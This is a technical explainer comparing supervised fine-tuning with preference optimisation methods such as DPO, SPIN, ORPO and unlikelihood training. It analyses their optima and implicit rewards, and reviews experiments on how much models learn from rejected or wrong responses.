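The gradients of SFT and preference optimisation overlap, but a gradient gives only the direction of the next step. Comparing the models that would minimise each method's loss, given unlimited data and training, helps show whether the two methods learn the same thing.

For SFT, let $\pi_E$ be the distribution from which the demonstrators draw their responses. The average loss has two parts:

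$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\left[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]=H(\pi_E)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

The entropy $H(\pi_E)$ measures how varied the demonstrations are and does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the optimum of SFT is the demonstrators' distribution. The KL-penalised objective behind RLHF and DPO has a different optimum, which is the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

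### Two optima from the same comparisons

These optima can differ even if the demonstrations are the chosen responses from the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 under the reference model. Judges compare A with C 900 times and B with C 100 times, and C loses 90% of the comparisons in each group. The chosen response is then A 810 times, B 90 times and C 100 times. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, so A and B have equal rewards and C's reward is about 2.2 lower.

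| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Optimum of SFT on the chosen responses | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

The optimum of DPO on the same pairs is the KL-penalised one, which leaves B twice as probable as A, as in the reference model, because the judges like the two equally. SFT makes A nine times as probable as B only because A appeared in nine times as many comparisons. B's 90 wins alone understate how much the judges like it, and the rejected responses are needed to show that those wins came from 100 comparisons.

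Any model that gives every response nonzero probability is the KL-penalised optimum for its own implicit reward. With $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards of the SFT optimum are 1.40 for A, −1.49 for B and −1.39 for C. B's reward is slightly lower than C's, although judges prefer B to C nine times out of ten.

SFT can also reach the KL-penalised optimum if a developer samples responses from the reference model and weights each one's loss by $e^{r/\beta}$. In the example with $\beta=1$, A and B would have nine times the weight of C. *RLHF in an SFT Way* derives reward-weighted training from the optimal policy in this way. The weights have to be computed from an existing reward, so this method does not learn one.

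### Deriving SFT as a search for a reward

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* makes a stronger claim, that the SFT loss itself follows from an objective that searches for a reward. The argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. It starts with a policy that should match the demonstrators while staying close to the reference model:

$$\min_\pi\; D_f\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad D_f\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E\big)=\sum_y\pi_E(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_E(y\mid x)}\right)$$

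$D_f$ is an f-divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions using a chosen convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The paper starts from distributions over individual tokens, but the argument is easier to follow if we treat a whole response as one action.

The next step uses the fact that a convex function is the upper edge of all the straight lines that lie below it. In symbols, $f(u)=\max_g\{ug-f^*(g)\}$, where $g$ is the slope of a line and the function $f^*$, the convex conjugate of $f$, fixes its height. Substituting this for $f$ and writing $-r$ for $g$ turns the objective into

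$$-\max_\pi\min_r\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[f^*(-r)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big\}$$

The variable $r$ now behaves like a reward. The policy tries to score highly on it, while the minimisation looks for an $r$ that is high on the demonstrators' responses and low on the policy's. Because the expression is convex in $r$ and concave in $\pi$, the two operations can change places. The inner problem is then to maximise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which is the RLHF objective. Its solution is the reweighted reference model, and its maximum value is $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the same normaliser as in the derivation of DPO. Only the reward remains to be found:

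$$-\min_r\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[f^*(-r)\right]+\beta\log Z(x)\Big\}$$

Finally, the paper uses total variation as the divergence. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1. The paper gives its conjugate as the identity, $f^*(t)=t$, so the objective to maximise becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting the implicit reward, $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, cancels the normalisers and leaves $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, which is $-\beta$ times the SFT loss, plus a constant.

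### The missing limit on the reward

The conjugate of total variation equals the identity only on a bounded range, which *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) gives as $[-\alpha,\alpha]$, with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ for total variation as defined here. *f-GAN* (2016), from which *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* takes its conjugates, notes that the function in the role of $g$ must stay within the permitted range. The proof in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* includes this limit in its intermediate steps and then drops it.

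With the limit in place, no two responses can differ in reward by more than 1, so one response can gain at most $1/\beta$ in log-probability relative to another, or 10 if $\beta=0.1$. Suppose the only demonstration for a prompt has a log-probability of −200 under the reference model. Reproducing it with certainty would reduce the total variation from about 1 to 0 but add $0.1\times200=20$ to the penalty. The true optimum raises the log-probability only to −190, whereas SFT would raise it to 0. Limiting the reward of each token instead of the whole response would be looser, but it would still prevent any token from having a probability of exactly zero.

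For smaller changes, the limit may not matter. In the three-response example, the implicit rewards of the SFT optimum span $2.89\beta$. If $\beta$ is below about 0.35, this span is less than 1, and total variation with the KL penalty has the same optimum as SFT. With $\beta=1$, the total variation optimum gives A a probability of 0.40 and B and C 0.30 each, well short of the demonstrators' distribution.

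Without the limit, the algebra is still valid, but it no longer describes total variation. The identity function on the whole real line is the conjugate of a "divergence" that is zero when the distributions match and infinite otherwise. Only one policy then has a finite loss, so the KL penalty cannot change which policy is optimal. This explains the paper's second conclusion, that ordinary SFT lacks an effective KL term.

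The paper also assumes that the initial reward is the same for every response to a prompt. This is harmless, since the reference model is the optimal policy under a constant reward. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* then concludes that SFT and DPO both search within the set of policies that are optimal for some reward. However, every policy with non-zero probabilities belongs to this set, so the conclusion would be equally true of training on random text.

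A change of variables is enough to show that SFT is equivalent to finding the reward that maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\beta\log Z(x)$, without total variation or distribution matching. In that sense SFT does learn a reward, with the same form as DPO's. SFT's reward reflects how much more often the demonstrators give a response than the reference model does, whereas DPO fits its reward to the outcomes of comparisons.

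### Experiments with gentler SFT

Ordinary SFT has no KL term, so the paper proposes a lower learning rate as a substitute. The team trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on synthetic conversations from UltraChat-200K, and then applied DPO. They reduced the SFT learning rate from the usual $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama and $1\times10^{-6}$ for Mistral. They also tried two divergences, Pearson $\chi^2$ and squared Hellinger, whose losses still partly constrain the policy. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

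| Form of SFT | Llama, SFT only | Llama, SFT and DPO | Mistral, SFT only | Mistral, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual learning rate | 5.8 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Lower learning rate | 6.3 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | 5.1 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 4.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

The lower learning rate made little difference to the SFT models but improved the models after DPO. Compared with the lower rate, the other divergences produced slightly worse SFT models but slightly better models after DPO, so choosing the SFT checkpoint with the best score may not produce the best final model.

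The gains were less consistent elsewhere. With SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model, the lower rate raised Llama's AlpacaEval score from 23.5 to 28.5. But Mistral's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, fell from 22.6 to 14.9. The baselines were public checkpoints from another team, so differences in training software may explain part of the gap.

Even a clear gain would not confirm the derivation. A lower learning rate shortens the distance the model travels in a fixed number of steps, but it doesn't change the optimum or pull the model back towards the reference. The alternative losses do restrain the model. With the value terms set to zero, the Pearson objective for a demonstration is $d-\tfrac14d^2$, where $d$ is the gain in log-probability over the reference model. It peaks at $d=2$, beyond which training makes the demonstration less probable. The Hellinger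 objective weights the SFT gradient by $1/(1+d)^2$, and this weight falls to a hundredth of its initial value by $d=9$. Deleting the rejected response from the DPO loss similarly leaves a gradient weight that shrinks as $d$ grows.

The paper offers more direct evidence that SFT models contain a reward. Its theory treats a model's logits as estimates of future reward, up to an unknown offset at each position in the text. The team used the logits to score partial solutions to 500 mathematics problems. Four Llama models, each trained on a different quarter of UltraChat, ranked the solutions almost identically. However, adding a constant to every logit changes this score without changing the model's probabilities. Since all four models started from the same weights, their agreement could come from pretraining rather than from what they learned from demonstrations.

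Two attempts to combine SFT and DPO failed. Training on both losses together gave poor results with every setting the team tried. The team then split both datasets into four parts and alternated between the methods. The length-adjusted win rate rose to 11.9% after the second round of DPO, fell to 4.8% after the next round of SFT, and rose to 13.3% after more DPO. Another round of SFT reduced it to 5.1%, and the last round of DPO did not restore it. The team interprets this as a conflict between the objectives, as one would expect if they have different optima. But the SFT and preference data came from different collections, so differences between the responses may also have contributed.

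### Why some scores require negative examples

A separate reward model cannot learn from good responses alone. If training only pushes up the scores of those responses, the model can reach a loss of almost zero by giving every response an enormous score. The scores of different responses are unconnected unless the data contrast one response with another.

A language model has that connection built in, because its probabilities sum to one. In the reward form of SFT, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\beta\log Z(x)$, the normaliser $Z(x)$ provides it. Adding 100 to every reward also adds 100 to $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the objective doesn't change. The gradient of $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the average gradient of the reward over the model's own responses, so SFT raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the model's current responses. SFT doesn't need to sample those responses, because the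 softmax computes the normaliser exactly for every token.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, addressed statistical models for which that sum is too expensive. Their method generates artificial "noise" from a known distribution $p_n$ and trains the model, by logistic regression, to tell real data from noise. If the model gives an example the score $s(y)$, and there are $\nu$ noise examples for each real one, the probability that the example is real is

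$$P(\text{real}\mid y)=\sigma\big(s(y)-\log p_n(y)-\log\nu\big)$$

The classifier mistakes noise for data if the scores are too high, and data for noise if they are too low. With enough examples, the best score is therefore the logarithm of the true probability, even though no normaliser has been computed. Gutmann's *NCE and its Generalizations* illustrates this with a bell curve whose height is a free parameter. If the curve were fitted to the data alone, its height would grow without limit, but ten noise samples for each data point are enough to determine it. As the number of noise samples grows, the method becomes as accurate as maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT.

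The noise only has to come from a known distribution. It does not have to be bad, and some of it may be indistinguishable from real data. Negative examples used this way calibrate a score without indicating quality. A normalised model does not need this calibration, so if rejected responses improve a language model, they must do so for another reason.

Normalisation also restricts which rewards a language model can express. *UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) trains the implicit reward to match scores for single responses, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and leaves out the $\log Z(x)$ term. If every possible response to a prompt scored 1, the model could not match these scores, because a positive implicit reward means that a response has become more probable, and all responses cannot become more probable at once. Comparisons avoid this problem because they depend only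 on differences between rewards.

### Adding rejected responses to instruction data

A developer can also turn an SFT dataset into preference pairs by adding rejected responses. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced one way to do this, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The dataset's response is always the chosen one and a fresh sample from the model is always the rejected one, with no judge comparing them. After training on these pairs with what is in effect the DPO loss, the new model generates the next set of rejected responses and becomes the next reference model.

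One of their example prompts is about how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The SFT model made up percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. The response in the dataset instead included a disclaimer about having no current data and named buses as historically the most popular. After one iteration, the model also said it lacked current knowledge and gave no figures.

Chen and colleagues proved that, if each iteration reaches the minimum of its loss, the new model is

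$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ plays the part of DPO's $\beta$. This is Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum, with rejected responses from the reference model, so $\lambda=1$ again gives the optimum of SFT. Smaller values overshoot. If the data contain two answers in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4 and the model gives each 0.5, an exact step with $\lambda=0.1$ produces 0.98 and 0.02, and the step after that puts almost all the probability on the other answer. For any $\lambda$ below one half, exact steps take the model further and further from the data, so in practice such runs depend on stopping well before the minimum.

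The rejected responses are fresh samples from the model, so the first update in each iteration is also, on average, an SFT update. The methods then diverge as the model changes while the rejected responses stay the same.

SPIN improved a model that gained little from further SFT. Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral 7B already fine-tuned on UltraChat and used 50,000 prompts from the same data. The average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four iterations, with gains of 2.66 points in the first and 1.32 in the second. Two more passes of SFT over the full dataset added less than one point. The score on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. After two iterations, the SPIN model also outperformed one trained by DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged. OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat dialogues, although Chen and colleagues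 describe the chosen responses as human data, so SPIN contrasted a stronger model's responses with a weaker one's. Since SPIN and SFT have the same target, the gain must come from how training approaches it with limited data, perhaps because recognising a good response is easier than producing one.

The signal disappears once the model matches the data, because the chosen and rejected responses then come from the same distribution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPACE* that the loss becomes constant at this point, so every model is optimal and training is unstable. But the loss is constant only if the two responses in each pair are identical. Suppose the data and the current model both give each of two answers a probability of 0.5. The SPIN loss is 0.69 if the model stays there, but with $\lambda=1$ it rises to 0.80 if the model moves to 0.8 and 0.2. Matching the data is therefore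 still the best solution. Noise is a more likely source of instability, because individual pairs still produce large updates that cancel only on average.

SPACE replaces the comparison with noise-contrastive estimation, using the current model as the source of noise. With one generated response $y'$ for each demonstration $y$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(d_\theta(y)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-d_\theta(y')\big)$$

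The term with $y'$ lowers the probability of the model's own response. The term with $y$ is the DPO loss with $\beta=1$ and the rejected response removed, so it does not encourage likelihood displacement as SPIN's loss does. Wang and colleagues observed this difference in the first iteration, when the implicit rewards of the demonstrations fell under SPIN and rose under SPACE.

Over five iterations, SPACE raised Mistral 7B's average score on ten benchmarks from 48.42 to 52.43. SPIN peaked at 49.33 in the third iteration and ended at 48.57. On school mathematics, SPACE raised the score from 37.68 to 46.02, while SPIN ended at 34.70, below the starting score. This comparison started from the pretrained model, whereas Chen and colleagues designed SPIN for a model already trained with SFT. Wang and colleagues also report that SPACE with 50,000 demonstrations outperformed SFT with 200,000. The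 theory does not predict this advantage, because SPACE has the same optimum as SFT and a language model needs no noise for calibration.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) address the vanishing signal in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* by adding a third response. Their method, T-SPIN, also trains the model to prefer its latest response to one from the initial model, so a contrast remains once the latest responses are as good as the demonstrations. They report results comparable to SFT with a quarter of the demonstrations. But T-SPIN also drops the reference model, and its loss is no longer minimised at the demonstrators' distribution. Suppose the data and the latest model both give two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the initial model gave each 0.5. With both of T-SPIN's constants set to 1, the next optimum is about 0.68 and 0.32, so the extra contrast moves the model away from data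 it had already matched.

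## Why imitation leaves plausible wrong answers likely

A model at the optimum of SFT would never make a mistake that the demonstrators never make, but real training stops well short of that point. Many of the mistakes that remain likely are near misses, which are plausible wrong responses that are close to a right one. A near miss shares most of its words with the right response, and the network represents the two similarly. Training that makes the right response more probable therefore tends to make the near miss more probable too.

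### How a right answer raises its near misses

Suppose two solutions to a word problem share their first 20 tokens and differ only in the last one, which is 12 in the right solution and 14 in the near miss. The model initially gives each shared token a probability of 0.8, then 0.5 to "12" and 0.3 to "14". After some SFT on the right solution, each shared token has a probability of 0.9, "12" has 0.7 and "14" has 0.2. The right solution is now about 15 times as probable as before, but the near miss is also about 7 times as probable, up from 0.35% to 2.4%. Training made the near miss's last token less likely, but it also made the 20 shared tokens more likely, which had a larger effect. The extra probability comes from responses that differ somewhere in those first 20 tokens.

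Responses with few words in common can also rise together, because the same weights produce both. After a small SFT step of size $\eta$ on a response $y$, the log-probability of another response $y'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\approx\eta\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The change is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. In the earlier three-answer example, each answer had its own logit, and the product for the right answer and the near miss was −0.42, so SFT on one made the other less likely. Shared features can reverse the sign. Suppose a model scores each answer by adding up the weights of its features. The right answer and the near miss share a feature of strength 2 because both are relevant replies in the requested format. Each also has a feature of strength 1 that the other lacks.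 All other text has none of these features. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| | Right answer | Near miss | All other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| After one SFT step on the right answer | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| After two SFT steps | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| After one pair step instead | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The first SFT step makes the near miss nine times as probable, although the training data never contained it. This happens because the SFT gradient equals the features of the demonstration minus the average features of the model's current responses. The near miss contributes to that average only in proportion to its probability, so normalisation corrects the error only weakly until it becomes common. At a probability of 3%, the near miss's own feature receives a push of −0.03, while the feature it shares with the right answer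 receives +1.9. By the second step the near miss has a probability of 28%, the two pushes are −0.28 and +0.41, and its probability starts to fall.

Making a near miss more likely is not necessarily harmful, since the probability of the right answer may rise faster. In the table, the odds of the right answer against the near miss improve from 0.7 to 1.8 after one SFT step and to 3.9 after two. A single pair step raises them to 4.9 but leaves nearly all the probability on other text. Studies of rejected responses therefore need to measure both the probability of those responses and the gap between them and the chosen ones.

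### Penalties for unwanted words

Researchers were training language models against unwanted text before DPO existed. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) addressed repetition. The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word. Given a passage about an aircraft in trouble, the model kept repeating a sentence about crashing. On average, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

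Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the usual loss for the next word $x_t$:

$$-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the words to discourage, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one version, $\mathcal{C}$ holds every earlier word in the passage except the true next word. In another, the model generates a continuation and the penalty applies to words in repeated phrases. A mechanical rule picks the words, so the method can include a negative term without a judge.

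Penalising repeated phrases for just 1,500 updates cut the share of duplicate phrases under greedy decoding from 44% to 14%. Using both versions of the penalty cut it to 6%, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting text to the original model's in 82% of comparisons. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, changed little, from 25.6 for the original model to 25.4 with the phrase penalty and 26.7 with both.

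Welleck and colleagues conclude that the likelihood objective itself causes repetitive text, but a model that optimised it exactly would, when sampled, repeat itself only as often as people do. Their results better support the view that training can leave errors that hardly affect the average loss but dominate the output under greedy decoding. They also found that different kinds of model can have the same loss, so a low SFT loss does not guarantee that a model has stopped producing a particular kind of bad text.

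Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, applied a penalty to whole responses that people had marked as bad. For each token of a bad response, the method samples an alternative from the model's other highly ranked tokens and compares the two logits:

$$\log\big(1+e^{\,s_--s_+}\big)$$

Here $s_-$ is the logit of the unwanted token and $s_+$ is the logit of the alternative. The expression equals $-\log\sigma(s_+-s_-)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with token logits in place of rewards. Unlikelihood training only lowers the probability of the unwanted token, whereas this loss also raises the logit of a specific alternative. That alternative is the model's own guess, so the method relies on the model already being fairly good.

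The team trained a 400-million-parameter chatbot on good and bad replies and tested it on toxic messages. A classifier rated 59.4% of the original chatbot's replies safe, compared with 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after one round with the Cringe loss. Another round, which added the chatbot's own new replies as labelled by the classifier, raised the figure to 99.9%. The same classifier supplied the labels and the final score, although the method also did better on a separate toxicity checker. On a test of avoiding contradictions, the figures were 79.3%, 92.3%, 95.3% and 96.5%, in the same order. None of these comparisons includes a chatbot given SFT on the good replies alone, so they do not separate the effect of the bad examples from that of the good ones.

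### SFT on the chosen responses alone

Rafailov and colleagues included the missing baseline in their DPO experiments and called it Preferred-FT. It applies SFT to the chosen response in each pair and ignores the rejected one. In summarisation, Preferred-FT and DPO started from the same SFT model. Preferred-FT did not significantly improve on that model, whereas DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in about 61% of GPT-4's comparisons.

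Imitating the chosen responses perfectly should have helped, because a consistent judge prefers the better of two samples from a model to a third sample two times in three. But the summaries in the preference data came from a different, though similar, SFT model, and judgements of summaries are noisy. When several people compared the same pairs of DPO and PPO summaries, they agreed with each other 65% of the time. Noise of that size would reduce the benefit of imitating the chosen responses.

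No SFT model was available for dialogue, so DPO started from the Preferred-FT model. In GPT-4's evaluation, the DPO model's replies beat the test set's chosen replies more than half the time. Neither experiment tracked the probability of the rejected responses, so they show that SFT on chosen responses fell short, but not why.

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Both rose throughout training, and some rejected responses became more probable than the chosen ones. Hong and colleagues explain that the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss does not directly penalise tokens other than the demonstrated one. The softmax penalises them indirectly, but evidently too weakly to offset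 the effect of training on features that the chosen and rejected responses shared, such as the style of a helpful dialogue.

Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), keeps the SFT loss and adds a comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)}-\log\frac{P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\right)$$

$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, so a long response is not penalised for its length. With $\lambda=1$ and the same model and data, the log-probability of the rejected responses fell, while that of the chosen ones rose about as much as under SFT. Training could therefore separate the two despite their shared style. A reward model preferred ORPO's responses to the SFT model's in 82.7% of comparisons, although the team had trained the reward model on the same preference dataset.

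A rejected reply in a dialogue may be acceptable, so a rise in its probability is hard to interpret. Mathematics gives a clearer test because answers can be marked right or wrong. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions per problem from Llama 2 70B Chat on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. SFT on the right solutions raised the log-probability of the wrong ones almost as much. SFT on the dataset's human-written solutions left a slightly wider gap between the model's right and wrong solutions, but barely raised the probability of the right ones.

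The team also trained with DPO alone, and with DPO plus an SFT term on the chosen solution. Adding the SFT term gave a loss that lowered the probability of the wrong solutions and raised that of the right ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MATH (competition problems). Every trained model had one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
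|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Doubling the number of pairs raised the GSM8K score to 66.9 for SFT and 74.8 for the combined loss, so a shortage of right solutions does not explain why SFT scored lower. Pang and colleagues suggest that SFT lags because the probability of wrong solutions rises along with that of right ones. But DPO alone also widened the gap between right and wrong solutions, and it did worse than SFT on both mathematics tests. On GSM8K, the log-probability of the right solutions fell during the DPO run, which is likelihood displacement. Separating right solutions from wrong ones was useful when the right solutions also kept or gained probability. The combined loss's advantage over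 SFT also varied by task, from 7.9 points on GSM8K to 0.9 on MATH.

### Learning right and wrong answers separately

All of these methods train a single model on chosen and rejected responses together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, avoided this problem by training two adapters on one base model. An adapter is a small set of added weights that is trained while the base model stays frozen. One adapter learned from questions with right answers and the other from questions with wrong answers. Both used the ordinary SFT loss, so the second adapter learned to imitate mistakes.

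To answer a multiple-choice question, the combined system, called Likra, scores each option by

$$\log\pi_+(a\mid q)-\log\pi_-(a\mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ the option, and $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ the models with the positive and negative adapters. Suppose the question is what a flower can become, and the positive model gives "a fruit" a probability of 0.10 and "a leaf" 0.12. On its own, it would choose the leaf. If the negative model gives them 0.05 and 0.15, the ratios are 2.0 and 0.8, and the system chooses the fruit. Both models rate an answer highly if it is relevant, fluent or common, and the subtraction removes what the two ratings share. If right and wrong answers are equally common beforehand, and both models are accurate, the ratio gives the odds that an answer is right. The score has the same form as in noise-contrastive estimation, with wrong answers as the noise. It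 uses negative feedback, but no negative term appears in training, because the minus sign enters only when the system ranks the options.

Hamdan and Yuret used 6,615 ARC science questions for training and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge for testing. They drew one wrong option at random for each training question. They repeated the experiment on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

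| Base model and test | No training | SFT on right answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

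On ARC-Challenge, going from 64 to 128 wrong answers took only eight more updates but raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of right answers in SFT added less than one point on average. Right answers were almost unnecessary. When the base model replaced the positive adapter, the learning curve had a similar shape and still ended well above SFT. In that version, an option's score is the negative adapter's implicit reward with its sign reversed, with the base model as the reference and $\beta=1$. Accuracy was highest when the score weighted the positive and negative models about equally.

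Hamdan and Yuret also measured how training changed the likelihood of right and wrong answers to the test questions. The positive adapter made the right answers more likely but hardly lowered the likelihood of the most likely wrong ones, as the mechanism described above would predict. The negative adapter made the wrong answers considerably more likely and the right ones less likely, although its training had included no right answers. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred mistakes cannot teach a model the facts it needs for unrelated test questions, so the base model must already contain most of the relevant knowledge. On this view, the negative adapter makes that knowledge usable by separating true answers from merely plausible ones.

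The team trained negative adapters on three kinds of wrong answer: near misses from the question's own options, such as "salt water" when asked which substance is a compound; wrong options from other ARC questions; and unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano". Near misses helped most, but even the unrelated text brought accuracy to 70%, compared with 66.3% for SFT.

This last result suggests that part of the gain has little to do with learning from mistakes. An adapter trained on answers that do not match their questions may learn to ignore the question. Dividing by its probabilities would then correct for how common each answer is in general, which alone can improve multiple-choice scores. The larger gain from near misses may also have other causes. Test writers may phrase wrong options differently from right ones, and the negative adapter could learn to recognise the phrasing. In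 HellaSwag, a language model generated the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so these cues could be even stronger. Phrasing is unlikely to be the whole explanation on ARC, because the same writers produced the wrong options for other ARC questions, and those helped less than near misses.

The method also only ranks answers it is given. The ratio can be high for a nonsensical string to which both models assign a very low probability, and multiple-choice tests exclude such strings in advance. Hamdan and Yuret note that the two-adapter design makes generating text hard, and suggest using the method to check answers. Their experiment is good evidence that near misses contain useful information that SFT on right answers does not use, but it does not measure how much a chatbot would gain from that information.

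### When the wrong answer is right for a similar question

When a question contains a negation, the plausible wrong answer is known in advance. A model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" may still answer "Madrid", because that is the right answer to an almost identical question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on such questions. When a model had answered the question correctly without the negation, it repeated the same answer under negation in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it originally.

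The team then trained Gemma 3 12B on about 15,000 pairs of original and negated prompts. SFT raised the probability of an alternative answer borrowed from another question of the same type. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the original answer without supplying an alternative, and DPO used the alternative as the chosen response and the original answer as the rejected one. All the methods included a KL penalty to preserve the model's answers to the original prompts. The table gives percentage results on new questions from the same source. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each category, such as cities or sports.

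| Training | Answer changed | New answer in the right category | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 99.7 | 90.9 |
| SFT | 96.8 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95 | 54.0 | 75.2 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 73.6 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 |

Imitation does not always leave a near miss likely. SFT suppressed the unwanted answer in most cases, even though its loss had no term targeting that answer. The model gave nearly the same answer to every question in a category, which works unless that answer is the one to avoid. When the original answer differed from the model's most common answer under negation, SFT raised the share of answers that changed from 53.2% to 94.8%. When the two were the same, the share fell from 34.2% to 18.8%. SFT had taught the model which answers to give under negation, but not to exclude the answer that a particular question ruled out.

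How the team chose the alternatives may have contributed to this. They drew each one at random from the other answers of its type, so a model that learned the pattern perfectly would spread its probability almost evenly across those answers. If it then always output its most probable answer, a slight preference for one city would make it output that city nearly every time.

Unlikelihood training and DPO almost always avoided the original answer, but about half of their new answers were not in the right category. This is unsurprising for unlikelihood training, which never specifies a replacement. DPO specifies one, but it can reduce its loss just by making the original answer less likely, and here it started from the base model without SFT on the alternatives. Results were similar on five other benchmarks, where 99.1% of SFT's new answers were in the right category, compared with 57.7% for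 unlikelihood training and 52.6% for DPO.

Yoon and colleagues designed the remaining method, adaptive logit inversion training (ALiT), to keep the category while excluding the original answer. Before training, they compute the model's logits for the first answer token with and without the negation. They extend the difference between the two until some alternative outranks the original answer, requiring a larger lead if the model was more confident in that answer. They then train the model to match the resulting distribution. ALiT has no separate penalty for the original answer, but its target gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including the one to avoid. A single demonstrated answer doesn't show how likely the alternatives should be.

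## What a pair of responses teaches that neither teaches alone

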